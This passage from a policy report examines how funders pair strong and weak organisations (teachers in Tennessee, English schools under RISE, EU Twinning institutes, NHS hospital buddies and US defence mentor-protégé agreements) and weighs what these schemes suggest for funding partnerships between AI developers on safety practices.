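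The comparison depends on which managers happened to be in the same group and whom they named as competitors, so it is less direct than an experiment that changes competition itself. Hardy and McCasland ran such an experiment in Ghana. According to Cai and Szeidl, a new weaving technique spread less when the experimenters increased competition.

These results support setting fees separately for each safety practice. Safeguards against biological misuse resemble the savings product, while methods that make AI agents more reliable are closer to the grant. A developer can also hold back more easily than the managers could. The managers either mentioned the grant or didn't, but an engineer can spend months at a partner company, answer every question and still leave out the most useful lessons.

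Firms in the more competitive groups did not gain measurably less from the meetings overall. Cai and Szeidl suggest that withholding may have had little effect, or that similar firms give each other better advice, which makes up for what they withhold. A funder choosing a helper faces the same trade-off, since the developer with the most relevant experience will often be a close rival.

### Applying the results to AI developers

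A call centre can see within days whether an agent is selling more. Serious AI accidents are too rare for a trial to judge help by counting them. Suppose help reduces a developer's risk of a serious accident from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need about 2,300 years of operation by developers with help and another 2,300 by developers without it. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take more than 500 years to supply that much data.

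Researchers would have to use proxies instead, such as how well a model resists attack or whether its developer has adopted a recommended practice. Adoption could be a misleading proxy. Students in the Kenyan business course changed how they worked but earned no more, and a developer could likewise write the incident plan its helper recommends without becoming safer.

The Tennessee ratings also had problems. Papay and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in skill scores reflected real differences between teachers. The principals who gave the scores knew which teachers had partners, and may have rated those teachers generously. The researchers could check the ratings against pupils' test results, but there is no equally good check on whether an AI developer has become safer.

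The finding most likely to carry over to AI developers is that partners should be matched on particular skills. It concerns how people learn and doesn't depend on how soon the benefit becomes visible. It also fits the fact that developers' rankings change from one safety practice to another. But the statistical evidence is marginal, and a second trial could overturn the finding.

AI developers would probably also be reluctant to help rivals, and may well be more reluctant than Nanchang's small firms. Those firms operated in a large market, where one competitor's grant could do them only limited harm. A few leading AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so each has more to lose when a rival improves.

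It is harder to predict how long the benefits would last. A good sales technique for internet packages works for months, but attacks on AI models change quickly and new models bring new weaknesses. The gains in Kenya faded when contact ended, so paired developers might need ongoing contact rather than a single half-year visit.

The people in these trials were also unusually willing. Fourteen of the district's 21 elementary and middle school principals volunteered, and the Nanchang firms had all responded to an invitation. Firms that ignored it had half as many employees on average. Most learners could also act on advice themselves, since a teacher runs her own classroom and an owner runs her own shop. An engineer at a large AI company may learn what to do but have no say over the budget or the release date. The trials therefore give good reason to expect pairing to help a developer that wants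 to improve but doesn't know how, and almost no reason to expect it to persuade a reluctant one.

A funder could still run a useful trial with only a handful of developers by randomising which weaknesses each pair works on first, instead of which companies take part. Each pair would list the problems that the helper knows how to fix, and the funder would randomly choose half of them for the first six months. Outside testers who didn't know which half had been chosen would then check all the problems on the list. Papay and colleagues made a similar comparison among teachers, but without randomising the skills. Weak teachers improved by 0.27 standard deviations in skills where their partner was strong, and by much less, if at all, in weak skills where their partner wasn't strong.

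Advice about one problem might also help with another, which would make the advice look less effective than it was. The test results also wouldn't reveal any risk compensation.

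## Funding the weaker partner: English schools and EU research

In the trials, researchers chose the partners. A government that wants partnerships for hundreds of organisations has to decide who receives the money and who finds the helper. England's Department for Education and the European Union both fund the weaker partner. In England, officials propose a helper for each struggling school, while in the EU, a research institute recruits its own partners and then competes for a grant.

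### How England pairs schools

Regional Improvement for Standards and Excellence (RISE) started with about 30 English schools in January 2025 and expanded that April. It offers every school conferences and examples of good practice. It also includes a pairing scheme, called targeted intervention, for schools that have failed to improve. By the end of February 2026, 400 schools were eligible for targeted intervention.

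The first of the scheme's five phases is eligibility. The Department for Education's *Regional improvement for standards and excellence (RISE)* (2025) defines a school as "stuck" if Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, graded it below Good at its last two inspections and it has not since changed structure, for example by joining a different group of schools. Officials also use their judgement. FFT Education Datalab, a research group for school data, counted 650 stuck schools in April 2025, but the department's list had only 215. Among secondary schools, officials mostly picked long-standing cases. They selected 36 of the 47 that had gone at least eight years without a Good grade and had poor exam results, but only 6 of the 49 that had held a Good grade within about the past three years.

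In the second phase, an adviser visits the school to diagnose its problems. The department had recruited 65 advisers by October 2025, many of them chief executives of multi-academy trusts, which each run several state schools. An adviser can recommend progress reviews alone, but nearly always recommends a supporting organisation too, typically another trust. The adviser and regional officials then agree on a suitable one. Advisers can't choose their own trusts, because that would be a conflict of interest.

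Next, the supporting organisation and the school write a costed improvement plan for the department to approve. Depending on the school's funding band, the plan can cost up to £40,000, £80,000 or £100,000. The highest limit was £120,000 until September 2025. In the fourth phase, the supporting organisation spends one to two years carrying out the plan, for instance by coaching teachers, reviewing the curriculum or lending staff. In the fifth phase, the adviser returns every term to review progress.

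The money normally goes to the school's responsible body (the trust or local authority in charge of it), and the supporting organisation invoices that body. The responsible body remains accountable for the school's performance. The supporting organisation is paid for delivering the agreed support and loses no money if exam results stay poor.

### What makes a match work

The department commissioned a series of interviews about RISE that will run until autumn 2027. *RISE targeted intervention* (Wilson, Cowen and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 90 interviews with advisers, headteachers, responsible bodies and supporting organisations, mostly from the summer and early autumn of 2025. For *RISE targeted intervention process evaluation, interim report 2*, Wilson, Suddaby and colleagues (2026) interviewed most of these people again the following winter and added 43 interviews about schools that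 had joined in the autumn. Interviews are useful for finding where a process gets stuck, but they can't establish whether pupils learned more. The researchers avoid exact counts in their findings and use "a few" to mean two to four people.

About half of the early matches went smoothly. In the other half, some schools wanted a different helper or none at all, and some advisers thought officials were choosing names almost at random. Most of these problems were eventually resolved, and advisers found the autumn round better organised.

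Schools in both rounds told Wilson and colleagues that how much they valued RISE depended most on the quality of the match. The best supporting organisations had experience of similar pupils, approached teaching in a similar way and listened before giving advice. Distance also mattered, and a few supporting organisations regarded an hour's travel as the limit. Officials accepted one headteacher's nomination of an organisation about 20 miles away, which allowed the two sides to build on an existing relationship.

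The Tennessee trial matched teachers on specific skills, whereas these headteachers emphasised trust and shared circumstances. Both may be necessary, since staff have to believe advice before they act on it. But unlike the trial, which measured pupils' test scores, the interviews measured satisfaction, and headteachers may rate a helper they like highly even if the help achieves little.

Rivalry between trusts hindered some matches. One adviser couldn't select the ideal trust for a school because competing trusts would have objected. Another interviewed five trusts and disliked most of them because they asked what they would gain from helping a school that would never join them. The trust this adviser chose was spending more than it would ever recover from the department. Several headteachers and responsible bodies had feared that a helper would try to take over their school, but Wilson and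 colleagues found that these fears mostly faded once the helper started work.

A grant that covers only costs therefore attracts helpers that are generous or hope for some other reward. An AI developer might hope to recruit the weaker partner's engineers or sell it services. A funder would need to ask about such motives before approving a match, as the adviser did with the five trusts.

Being chosen for help can also embarrass a school. In the first round, a few headteachers and responsible bodies said that the public label "stuck school" had hurt morale, especially where a school was already improving. According to Schools Week's *Heads ‘on trial’*, the department replied that it had little choice about publishing the names, because anyone could work them out from its criteria, and that it now uses the word "stuck" less.

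Nobody interviewed about the autumn schools complained of stigma, but this is only weak evidence that the problem has gone. If three of the 53 headteachers and responsible bodies in the first round had raised it, and complaints were just as common in the autumn group, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of its 28 members would mention it.

### Rushed plans and overstretched helpers

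Supporting organisations had about two weeks to get to know a school and write its plan. Most people involved thought this was too short. Officials had hoped to give the autumn schools longer, so they sent advisers in earlier. But they then took longer to secure the supporting organisations, which used up the time saved.

The rush to meet the deadline affected the plans. One headteacher said the supporting organisation had written the school's plan to meet the deadline, and that the work then differed from the plan. A few schools found their plans too complicated, including one with 25 separate actions. Most of the first schools later changed their plans, usually in small ways, as they learned more about what they needed. Some of those involved found the formal procedure for changes slow and full of paperwork. Even so, most headteachers expected to complete their plans within two years.

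Capacity was another difficulty. Some supporting organisations were helping several schools at once, and a few headteachers said that a shortage of staff had led their helper to reduce specialist support or drop whole parts of the plan. Some supporting organisations spent more time than the plan had budgeted for and did the extra work unpaid. Small schools had the opposite problem, because a large trust could send more visitors and ideas than their few senior teachers could absorb.

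Termly reviews didn't always measure improvement. Wilson and colleagues describe confusion over the traffic-light ratings that advisers used. Some schools received a green rating because work was under way, although nobody had yet observed any effect. Funders who pay for effort commonly face this risk, since activity is easier to record than improvement.

No pupils at the schools in the evaluation had sat external exams since their school's support began. Some headteachers reported more consistent teaching or better attendance, but a few believed their schools would have improved without RISE. So far, the programme has shown that a government can arrange partnerships for several hundred organisations and that most participants welcome them, but not whether the partnerships raise standards.

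### How EU institutes find their own partners

The EU's Twinning grants support institutes in "Widening countries", its term for member and associated countries with weaker research systems. The grants are part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. An institute in a Widening country leads each project and must recruit at least two leading international institutions, under the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* work programme. The partners write a proposal together, and the Commission funds the highest-rated proposals.

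CORDIS's *Twinning*, the text of the 2026 call, describes grants of up to three years for staff exchanges, expert visits, workshops and summer schools between the partners. The leading institutions must also help the weaker one improve its research management, including by setting up or strengthening a dedicated team. An institute that learns to write better grant applications and administer larger projects can continue to benefit after its partners leave.

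The partners can spend no more than 30 per cent of the grant on research, and at least half of that share must go to the weaker institute. With a grant of €1.5 million, for example, they could spend up to €450,000 on research, of which the leading institutions could receive at most €225,000. The cap prevents an institute from using the grant mainly as a research subsidy. The Commission allows some research because it gives the partners a reason to stay involved, according to the 2021 call on CORDIS. Leading researchers may care more about making a joint discovery than about earning a fee for teaching.

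The 2026 call had a budget of €223 million and attracted 1,905 proposals, according to the European Research Executive Agency, which runs the competition. The Commission funded 179 of them, or 9.4 per cent. The Latvian Council of Science's *Horizon Europe Twinning Call Results Announced* (2026) explains that the Commission had expected to fund about 210, but applicants asked for larger grants than it had assumed. Helpers were evidently willing to take part, but more than 1,700 groups of partners planned projects that weren't funded.

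| | RISE targeted intervention | Twinning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive help | Schools with repeated low inspection grades | Institutes in countries with weaker research systems |
| Who finds the helper | Officials and an adviser | The institute itself |
| Funding for each project | Up to £100,000 | €0.8–1.5 million recommended |
| Length of support | One to two years | Up to three years |
| Time to prepare the plan | About two weeks | Three months from launch to deadline |

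A second, more ambitious EU scheme, Teaming, pairs an institute in a Widening country with a leading institution to create a new research centre or modernise an existing one. The EU expects other funders, such as national governments, to contribute as well.

### What the EU schemes achieved

SwissCore's *Widening actions create a positive impact* summarises a 2022 impact report on 295 projects from Twinning, Teaming and ERA Chairs, a related scheme that helps institutes recruit leading researchers. More than 70 per cent of Teaming projects won new competitive funding. About half of the peer-reviewed publications from each scheme appeared in high-impact journals. Twinning participants said that training, conferences and expert visits contributed most to the quality of their research, although the pandemic had disrupted many of these activities.

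Teaming's dependence on other funders caused delays. In surveys of projects from two grant rounds, 40 per cent and 28 per cent of respondents said the additional funding had arrived late. Teaming projects also had trouble recruiting researchers from abroad and earning income from their results, according to the Czech government agency DZS's account of an audit by the European Court of Auditors.

The budget for all EU measures to support Widening countries grew from €935 million in 2014–2020 to €2.95 billion in 2021–2027, but the European Court of Auditors (2022) concluded that lasting change would depend mostly on national authorities. An institute can learn a lot from its partners and still lose its best researchers if its government pays them poorly.

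The success rates are hard to interpret because the Commission chose the best proposals. Institutes that can win a competitive Teaming grant are likely to win other competitions too. The 70 per cent figure would be persuasive only if similar institutes without Teaming grants had won new funding much less often.

### Who gets help when applicants choose

Competition also affects which countries benefit. An analysis by Science|Business, a research policy news outlet, found that the Widening countries most in need of extra research funding received the least support from Twinning. Southern countries such as Greece, Portugal and Cyprus already do fairly well in EU research programmes. Greece ranks seventh among EU members for Horizon Europe funding, with almost €1.7 billion. According to DZS's *Spreading excellence and widening participation*, the impact report on the earlier schemes likewise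 found that Portugal, Cyprus, Poland and Estonia had won the most projects.

This is probably because an institute needs contacts and experience to get the help. It must persuade two leading institutions to join, then write a proposal that beats nine out of ten others. Those institutions have reason to prefer a fairly capable partner, which will be easier to work with and more likely to win. National support matters too, and a country without experts to check proposals would fall further behind. In Poland, more than 100 research teams said they planned to apply, and experts at the country's network of advice centres checked 40 proposals in advance, according to KPK NCBR, which is part of that network.

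In 2022, the Council of the European Union noted the auditors' recommendation for a more even geographical spread. According to Science|Business' *Call to improve Widening programme* (2022), member states also asked the Commission to monitor how efficiently the programme works.

England's method can reach organisations that would never have applied to an open competition. One adviser recalled a headteacher who asked why the adviser had come, since the school was already making progress. By the adviser's account, the headteacher agreed that the school needed support after the two had toured the classrooms and talked.

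The English government also has more influence over its schools than a typical funder has over an AI developer. It finances them, and before RISE it would have moved some of them to a new trust, so a school has good reason to cooperate even if its headteacher is doubtful. An AI developer could decline, so a funder that assigns partners would probably need a regulator's support or control over something the developer wants.

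A funder could combine the two methods by letting the weaker partner nominate a helper and then vetting the choice. RISE already does this in some cases. The weaker partner might nominate too gentle a critic, so the funder would have to compare the nominee's strengths with an independent diagnosis of the weaker partner's problems. English hospitals provide further evidence on partnerships that a regulator imposes.

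### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Any scheme that selects the weakest performers faces a statistical problem called regression to the mean. An organisation's score depends partly on lasting quality and partly on luck. Those at the bottom of a ranking have usually had worse luck than average, and their luck will probably be better next time. Their scores therefore tend to rise even if nobody helps them.

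Suppose the average school scores 0 and luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores. A school's expected score next year is then 0.8 times its score this year. If officials choose schools that score −1.0, they can expect an average of −0.8 the following year even if they do nothing. A careless evaluator would credit the partners with an improvement of 0.2.

The effect is larger when the measure is less reliable. With skill ratings as unreliable as Tennessee's, a teacher who scored one point below average could expect to recover about half a point without any help. Selecting on several years of results reduces the effect because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If officials in the school example chose schools whose scores averaged −1.0 over three years, the expected improvement without help would fall from 0.2 to about 0.08.

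RISE mostly selects schools with years of poor grades, so regression to the mean should be modest. FFT Education Datalab has tested this by examining what happened to similar schools before RISE existed, using Progress 8, which measures how much progress pupils make at secondary school compared with others who started at the same level.

The researchers began with the 106 stuck secondary schools on the department's list. They then identified the secondary schools that were stuck in August 2019 and removed any that closed within a year. For each RISE school, they looked for earlier schools with the same leadership inspection grade, type of governance and history of structural change. From these, they used a statistical score to find one with similar exam results and a similar time since its last Good grade. They repeated the process with schools that were stuck in August 2022.

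Neither group improved much. The 2019 group's average score was slightly higher in 2022, then fell a little in each of the next two years. The 2022 group's average fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024. So regression to the mean probably wouldn't explain a clear rise in the RISE schools' average.

Trusts and local authorities were already trying to improve these earlier schools, so the comparison estimates what RISE adds to ordinary efforts, which is what a funder needs to know. But the pandemic affected the results, Ofsted changed its inspection framework, and nobody can reproduce the judgements officials would have made in 2019. Progress 8 also compares schools with each other, so if RISE's general advice improved every school, the measure would not show it.

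Random assignment would avoid most of these difficulties. FFT Education Datalab notes that the department could ideally have given targeted support to a random half of the 215 schools and left the rest to existing arrangements, but it did not. The first Progress 8 scores after support began should appear in 2027.

An evaluation of Twinning could use unsuccessful applicants as a comparison group. In *The Horizon effect*, Mitra and Niakaros did something similar for about 40,000 companies that had applied to an earlier EU research programme, using difference-in-differences. This method compares how much two groups change over the same period. If the funded group grows by 12 per cent and the other by 8 per cent, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The method is reliable only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the funding. For Twinning, the fairest comparison would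 be between proposals just above and just below the funding cut-off, because their quality should be nearly the same.

### What an AI funder would need

A funder that assigned partners would need an eligibility test. It would probably have to commission one, because public ratings of AI developers depend heavily on what the companies disclose, whereas Ofsted inspects every school. Outside testers could attack each developer's safeguards under identical conditions, as FAR.AI did, and repeat the tests a few months later. Only developers that did badly on the same practice both times would qualify, which would reduce regression to the mean. Under the Twinning method, the test could be simpler, perhaps excluding only the strongest developers in each practice. But the most careful of the eligible developers would probably write the best applications, so the funder should reserve part of its budget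 for those with the worst test results.

The matching body would be harder to set up than in England, where officials can choose from many trusts, because only a few AI developers are strong enough to help with the most difficult practices. If an adviser came from one of these developers and had to exclude it, the choice might shrink from three helpers to two. Former employees and independent testers would make better advisers, provided they had no financial stake in a possible helper. If developers chose their own partners, the funder would not need a matching body, but it would still need experts to judge proposals. It might also publish a list of willing helpers and their strengths, because a developer with weak containment may not know which others do it well.

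RISE gives the funder a reason to pay for a diagnosis before asking for a costed plan. In two months, the helper's engineers could inspect the weaker partner's systems and find out who can change them. Twinning's timetable is too slow to copy directly. Its 2026 projects were due to start in November, seven months after the proposal deadline, and a developer might replace the model in question before work began. The budget should allow for changes and cover the helper's full costs. In the invented example, the help took $2 million of staff time, many times the largest RISE grant. Twinning's limit on research spending is worth adapting, to keep the grant from paying for a more capable model.

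The funder should set the review date and choose the test before the help begins. Six months might be long enough for a practice such as blocking known attacks. The test should cover whichever model the developer is selling by then, and a later review should check whether the improvement has lasted. Progress reports from the helper aren't a substitute for testing, as the green ratings in England showed.

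There are too few AI developers for a funder to find a close match for each one, as FFT Education Datalab did for schools. The funder could instead compare individual weaknesses, recording when testers discover each one and when the developer fixes it. If developers without a partner usually took a year to fix a certain kind of weakness, a scheme that got it fixed in three months would have a strong case for continued funding. The funder would need to start keeping these records well before it paired anyone.

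## Paying the stronger partner: English hospitals and US defence suppliers

RISE pays a helper's costs, and the helper earns nothing extra if the school improves. In 2013, the English health service offered some hospitals a bonus for improving a failing partner. Since the early 1990s, the US Department of Defense has instead rewarded large contractors for helping small suppliers, whatever the result.

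### The hospital bonus

In 2013, Sir Bruce Keogh reviewed 14 hospital trusts with high death rates. A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals. Regulators placed 11 of the trusts in special measures, which meant closer supervision and extra support, and paired most of those 11 with more successful trusts, known as buddies.

Monitor regulated foundation trusts, which are more independent than other trusts. In 2013–14 it reimbursed the helpers of five foundation trusts a total of £742,000, an average of £148,400 per trust helped, according to HSJ, a trade magazine for health service managers. Sir David Dalton, chief executive of Salford Royal, one of the helpers, said the main cost had been covering for senior staff while they worked at the other trust.

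Monitor also offered these helpers a bonus, set as a percentage of their costs. The table applies Monitor's bonus scale to the average reimbursement.

| Result at the supported trust | Bonus | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves special measures at the first opportunity | 100 per cent (£148,400) | £296,800 |
| Stays, but inspectors find better leadership and improvement in at least one other area | 75 per cent (£111,300) | £259,700 |
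| Makes some improvement with the helper's support | 50 per cent (£74,200) | £222,600 |
| None of these | None | £148,400 |

Half of the bonus was fairly easy to earn, so the reward for a complete success was smaller than it looks. Suppose a helper expects to receive at least the 50 per cent bonus, and that extra effort nobody can see would raise its partner's chance of leaving special measures by 30 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a poor test. The effort would bring in 0.3 × £74,200, or about £22,000 on average, which is a small reward for months of work by senior doctors and managers.

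Linking the bonus to costs also gave helpers a reason to spend more. A helper that expected a 75 per cent bonus would make £7,500 on every extra £10,000 it claimed, even if the extra spending achieved nothing. A fixed bonus would have avoided this.

### What happened to the pairs

HSJ lists ten pairs and the result of each after about a year. Monitor's bonus covered only the first five. The NHS Trust Development Authority, which was responsible for the other five supported trusts, was still working out its own approach to incentives.

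| Supported trust | Helper | Bonus on offer | Left special measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basildon and Thurrock | Royal Free London | Yes | Yes |
| Northern Lincolnshire and Goole | Sheffield | Yes | Yes, with continued support |
| Burton | Birmingham | Yes | No |
| Tameside | South Manchester | Yes | No |
| Medway | East Kent | Yes | No |
| George Eliot | Birmingham | No | Yes |
| Buckinghamshire | Salford Royal | No | Yes, with continued support |
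| East Lancashire | Salford Royal | No | Yes, with continued support |
| North Cumbria | Northumbria | No | No |
| United Lincolnshire | Sheffield | No | No |

Two of the five trusts whose helpers could earn a bonus left special measures, compared with three of the other five. This difference doesn't show that the bonus failed. Even if the bonus had raised each trust's chance of leaving to 70 per cent, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that two or fewer of the five would leave. The other helpers may also have hoped for a bonus later. Monitor had not yet paid any bonuses when HSJ published its figures.

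Birmingham and Sheffield each helped one trust that left special measures and one that didn't, so having a good helper was evidently not enough. A bonus for results makes the helper bear the risk that its partner is in worse condition than expected or ignores its advice.

Leaving special measures was also an unreliable sign of lasting improvement. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole left, but Good Governance Institute's *Buddying in the NHS* (2018) reports that by 2018 it had a new helper, East Lancashire, which had itself received help from Salford Royal five years earlier. East Lancashire's progress is about the best result a pairing scheme could produce, although the trust co-wrote the paper. Monitor's scale took no account of what happened after a trust left special measures, so any bonus for Sheffield didn't depend on whether the improvement at Northern Lincolnshire and Goole lasted.

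### What the partners thought

The Department of Health commissioned the trusts' own trade association, the Foundation Trust Network, to review the partnerships. Its *Review of buddying arrangements, with a focus on trusts in special measures* (2014) drew on interviews with leaders, mostly chief executives, at eight supported trusts and six helpers. Some trusts declined to take part, including some whose partnerships had failed, so the review may make pairing look more successful than it was.

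The pairs that regulators imposed did worst. At best, they failed to agree on a programme of work and felt they had achieved little or nothing. In a few cases, the two sides clashed badly. Partners that had chosen each other, often because their chief executives already knew one another, usually did better. One chief executive said it had helped to find a buddy who didn't consider him or her one of the worst in the country.

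Choice may not explain the whole difference. A chief executive who can phone a respected colleague for help is probably better connected than one who waits for a regulator to propose somebody, and may also be readier to admit that something is wrong. Trusts with such chief executives might have improved more under any arrangement. But one helper worked both with a trust the regulator had paired it with and with a trust that had chosen it. The paired trust said it needed help with particular services, which the helper was badly placed to provide. The trust that had chosen the helper worked with it on everything from strategy to involving doctors in decisions, and the two spoke several times a week. When the helper lacked expertise in a service, it found another organisation that had it.

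Several supported trusts would have preferred a few helpers with different strengths. This agrees with the evidence from Tennessee that people should be matched on particular skills.

Helpers told the Foundation Trust Network that they took part almost entirely out of a sense of public service. Most felt underpaid, and many felt overstretched because nobody had realised how much work the partnerships would involve. The partnership that the review presents as a success involved about 200 people from the supported trust and 30 from the helper, but the helper was still sometimes unavailable. Another helper couldn't spare anyone for a long secondment, and its chief executive complained that people seemed to think a high-performing trust had "lots of people sitting around waiting to be deployed".

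Helping another organisation can harm the helper's own work. The Good Governance Institute cites a warning from the King's Fund, a health research charity, that standards at good hospitals could fall if their leaders were distracted by another hospital's problems. The same could happen at an AI developer that lends out its best testers shortly before releasing a model. A hospital can hire temporary managers while its own are away, but an AI developer may be unable to find temporary replacements for people who know how to test a leading model for dangerous abilities.

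Nearly everyone thought buddies were cheaper than management consultants. Several helpers' chief executives said similar support from a consultancy would cost between £5 million and £10 million, which would make the average reimbursement only 1.5 to 3 per cent of the commercial price. HSJ's source put the proportion at about 10 per cent. These are opinions from people inside the scheme, and nobody compared what a buddy and a consultancy achieved. One supported trust's chief executive wondered whether sending managers on study trips would have been equally good value.

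None of the supported trusts credited its improvement to buddying alone. Some said they would have struggled without their buddy, but many said they had started work before the buddy arrived and had largely improved on their own. One helper called its contribution "the icing on the cake". Another spent part of its fee on repainting the supported trust's shabby corridors and reported that morale improved. A bonus for results would require some way of judging how much such help contributed to a trust's next inspection result, which would be hard.

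The review also describes a scheme that relies on reciprocity. An English council can ask senior staff from other councils to spend three or four days examining a problem it chooses. By March 2014, councils had contributed more than 2,500 days of senior staff and councillors' time. Many visitors came because they hoped to take ideas home. An evaluation by Cardiff Business School found that council staff were less defensive with these visitors because the visit wasn't an inspection. Such short visits might suit AI developers with different strengths, since each could expect to learn something.

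### The later evaluation of special measures

Buddying continued as one part of special measures. The most thorough study of the regime, *Rapid evaluation of the Special Measures for Quality and challenged provider regimes* (Fulop, Capelas Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), combined national data with case studies of eight trusts. Some of these trusts were in a milder regime for those at risk of entering special measures.

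Only 15.8 per cent of trusts in special measures left within 24 months. If a helper had the same chance of earning Monitor's full bonus, the bonus would be worth about £23,000 on average, not counting the smaller awards. The real chance would have been lower, because the first opportunity to leave came well before 24 months.

Trusts in the two regimes improved relative to national trends in treating emergency patients within four hours, in death rates and in delays transferring patients out of hospital. The researchers found no such link for cancer treatment or planned care. But regulators had selected these trusts for poor performance, so part of the improvement was probably regression to the mean.

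The effect of buddying also cannot be separated from the effects of other changes at these trusts. Of the eight trusts in the case studies, five had a buddy, but seven had major leadership changes and seven had an improvement director, an experienced manager whom the regulator sent to advise them. Trusts in special measures could also apply for up to £500,000 to spend on improvement. They spent such money mainly on consultants and extra posts, and some feared having to "spend their way out of special measures". Some trusts later entered a separate regime for those in financial trouble, according to Nuffield Trust's *Special measures for quality* (2021), an interview with two of the researchers.

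Interviews by Fulop and colleagues support the earlier findings on matching. Trusts did not always think the regulator's first choice of buddy was good. A senior director at one trust described being paired with a large city teaching hospital that worked on "things we didn't need immediate help with". Trusts preferred helpers that were nearby, similar in type and size, and experienced with the same problems.

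Dalton raised a more basic objection in a 2014 review for the government, which the Good Governance Institute summarises. He argued that buddying had struggled to bring about real change because helpers could advise but not decide, and he wanted successful trusts to have more formal powers over struggling ones. As head of a successful trust he stood to gain from this, but his objection is serious for any bonus scheme, because it's risky to accept payment for results when someone else makes all the decisions.

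In 2016, regulators approved Dalton's trust and three others with experience of buddying as the first to lead groups of hospitals. A helper could therefore hope to expand, and that prospect may be worth much more to an ambitious organisation than £148,400. It also gives a struggling partner reason to fear a takeover. The Foundation Trust Network found that buddies had trouble separating the two roles when they were also planning to acquire the trust they were helping.

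### What high performers receive in 2026

The health service now rewards strong hospitals mainly by giving them more freedom. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* offers consistently strong organisations lighter supervision and more flexibility over capital spending. They may also be able to apply for advanced foundation trust status, which brings further autonomy. In return, NHS England expects them to help lead improvement across the health service and share good practice in areas where they excel. The framework mentions no fee or bonus for this work.

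The reward is only loosely tied to helping others. A trust qualifies largely on its own results, although its capability rating also considers how well it works with others. The assessment for advanced status considers this too, according to NHS England's *Advanced foundation trusts*, which lists eight trusts in the first wave of candidates. A trust could probably qualify by running excellent hospitals and doing only a modest amount for its neighbours.

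One rule may discourage strong trusts from merging with struggling ones, which is the most demanding kind of help. NHS England does not adjust a strong trust's performance score to allow for the services it takes on in a merger, so the trust may fall in the published league table, although officials consider separately how well it is managing the merger. An AI regulator that graded developers would have to avoid a similar penalty. If a developer's grade fell whenever a company it had helped had an accident, the developer would avoid the companies that needed help most.

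### How the US defence scheme pays mentors

Congress had set a goal of awarding 5 per cent of defence contract spending to small disadvantaged businesses. The Department of Defense missed the goal in the early years, and large contractors said there weren't enough qualified firms. In 1990, Congress therefore authorised the Mentor-Protégé Program, in which large contractors help small firms compete for contracts.

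The US Department of Defense can reward a mentor in two ways, according to *Small Business Contracting* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Under a reimbursable agreement, the department pays the mentor's costs. Under a credit agreement, the mentor receives no money, but the help it gives counts towards its goals for subcontracting to small businesses. A mentor that is struggling to find enough suitable subcontractors may value the credit more than the cash.

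The mentor chooses its own protégé and assesses what that firm needs. The two agree on a programme of up to three years, which can include management advice, technical training, loans and subcontracts. The mentor reports on progress every six months. Another defence agency reviews each agreement annually, checking the costs and the progress reports, and its findings affect how much the mentor can claim in later years.

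Congress had provided $437.7 million by the end of the 2006 fiscal year, and the department had approved 910 agreements. That is about $480,000 per agreement, including the programme's running costs.

A defence mentor has less reason to withhold help than an AI developer would. Its protégé is usually a potential supplier, so a better protégé can make the mentor's own products better or cheaper. The mentor therefore loses little profit to rivalry and may even gain. A payment that covers costs can be enough for such a mentor but far too little for a company that is training a competitor.

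The US Small Business Administration runs a mentor-protégé programme without such payments. A mentor and its protégé can form a joint venture and bid for government contracts reserved for small businesses, which the mentor is too large to win alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Mentor-Protégé Programs* counts 1,565 active agreements under this programme and describes it as the most widely used federal mentor-protégé programme. The defence programme had 78 in June 2016. The two counts may come from different years, and the Small Business Administration accepts a wider range of firms, but access to contracts is a strong incentive even without a grant.

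### What the audits found

GAO has examined the defence programme repeatedly, and its main complaint has barely changed. *Contract Management* (2001) reported that some protégés had become more successful, but that no data could show whether the programme was responsible. The department had met the 5 per cent goal every year since 1992, but GAO could not tell how much the programme had contributed. It also could not tell whether contractors still needed to be paid to help small firms or would have done so anyway.

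GAO recommended that the department ask protégés what they had gained. Officials replied that this would burden small firms, which weren't being paid to take part, and that the answers would be subjective. They decided against it, so the department continued to rely on what mentors told it.

GAO's *Contract Management* (2007) reports a survey of all 76 protégé firms that had recently left the programme and could be contacted, of which 48 replied. Of those that gave an opinion, 93 per cent said the programme had improved their overall capabilities at least a little. But 28 per cent said it had not increased their contracts, and 24 per cent said it had not increased their revenue. About a fifth had not received the mentoring they expected. The dissatisfied firms complained of uncommitted mentors, among other things.

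The protégés credited the programme with about $131 million in extra revenue, but one firm reported $75 million of that. The median among the 25 firms that gave a figure was $1 million. These are the firms' own estimates, and firms that gained little may have been less likely to reply.

The department's annual reports to Congress were weaker evidence still. They relied on the mentors' progress reports, which the department sent to Congress in March but did not finish checking until September. For the 2004 fiscal year, officials never reviewed 40 of the 183 active agreements. Of the reports they did review, 30 per cent did not show whether the protégé agreed with the mentor's account. Protégés were also supposed to report on their progress for two years after leaving, but hardly anyone enforced this. The first reminder letter went out in April 2006, after the auditors asked to see the reports.

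The reviewers found the mentors' costs reasonable in every agreement they checked for 2003 and 2004. But the programme was much better at establishing what mentors spent than at finding out whether the spending did any good.

Ten years later, GAO estimated that 27 per cent of active agreements lacked something the rules required. A quarter lacked the signatures of both partners. The programme office had written a checklist to prevent such omissions but did not require anyone to use it, because it didn't want to micromanage. It had also set no targets for the results it measured.

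Each annual report from 2011 to 2015 showed that protégés' revenue and staff numbers grew during the programme. But revenue fell in the two years after firms left, and so did staff numbers wherever the department had data. One possible reason is that mentors had been giving their protégés subcontracts, which ended with the agreement. If so, part of the growth was business from the mentor. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether former protégés still did better than they would have without help.

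An advisory board reviewed the programme in 2022. According to Federal News Network, it criticised the department for still keeping records in PDF files, which slowed approvals and gave both companies extra paperwork. The board recommended a single office to oversee small-business programmes. It also wanted agreements to last three years instead of two, because two years was often too short for a protégé to become an independent supplier.

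Despite all of this, a rule in the Federal Register (2022) extended the programme's deadlines for signing new agreements and paying mentors, and allowed more kinds of firm to become protégés. Congress then made the programme permanent in the defence authorisation act for the 2023 fiscal year. After more than thirty years, many of its users are satisfied and it still has political support, but there is no convincing estimate of its effect.

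### How helpers can exploit each payment rule

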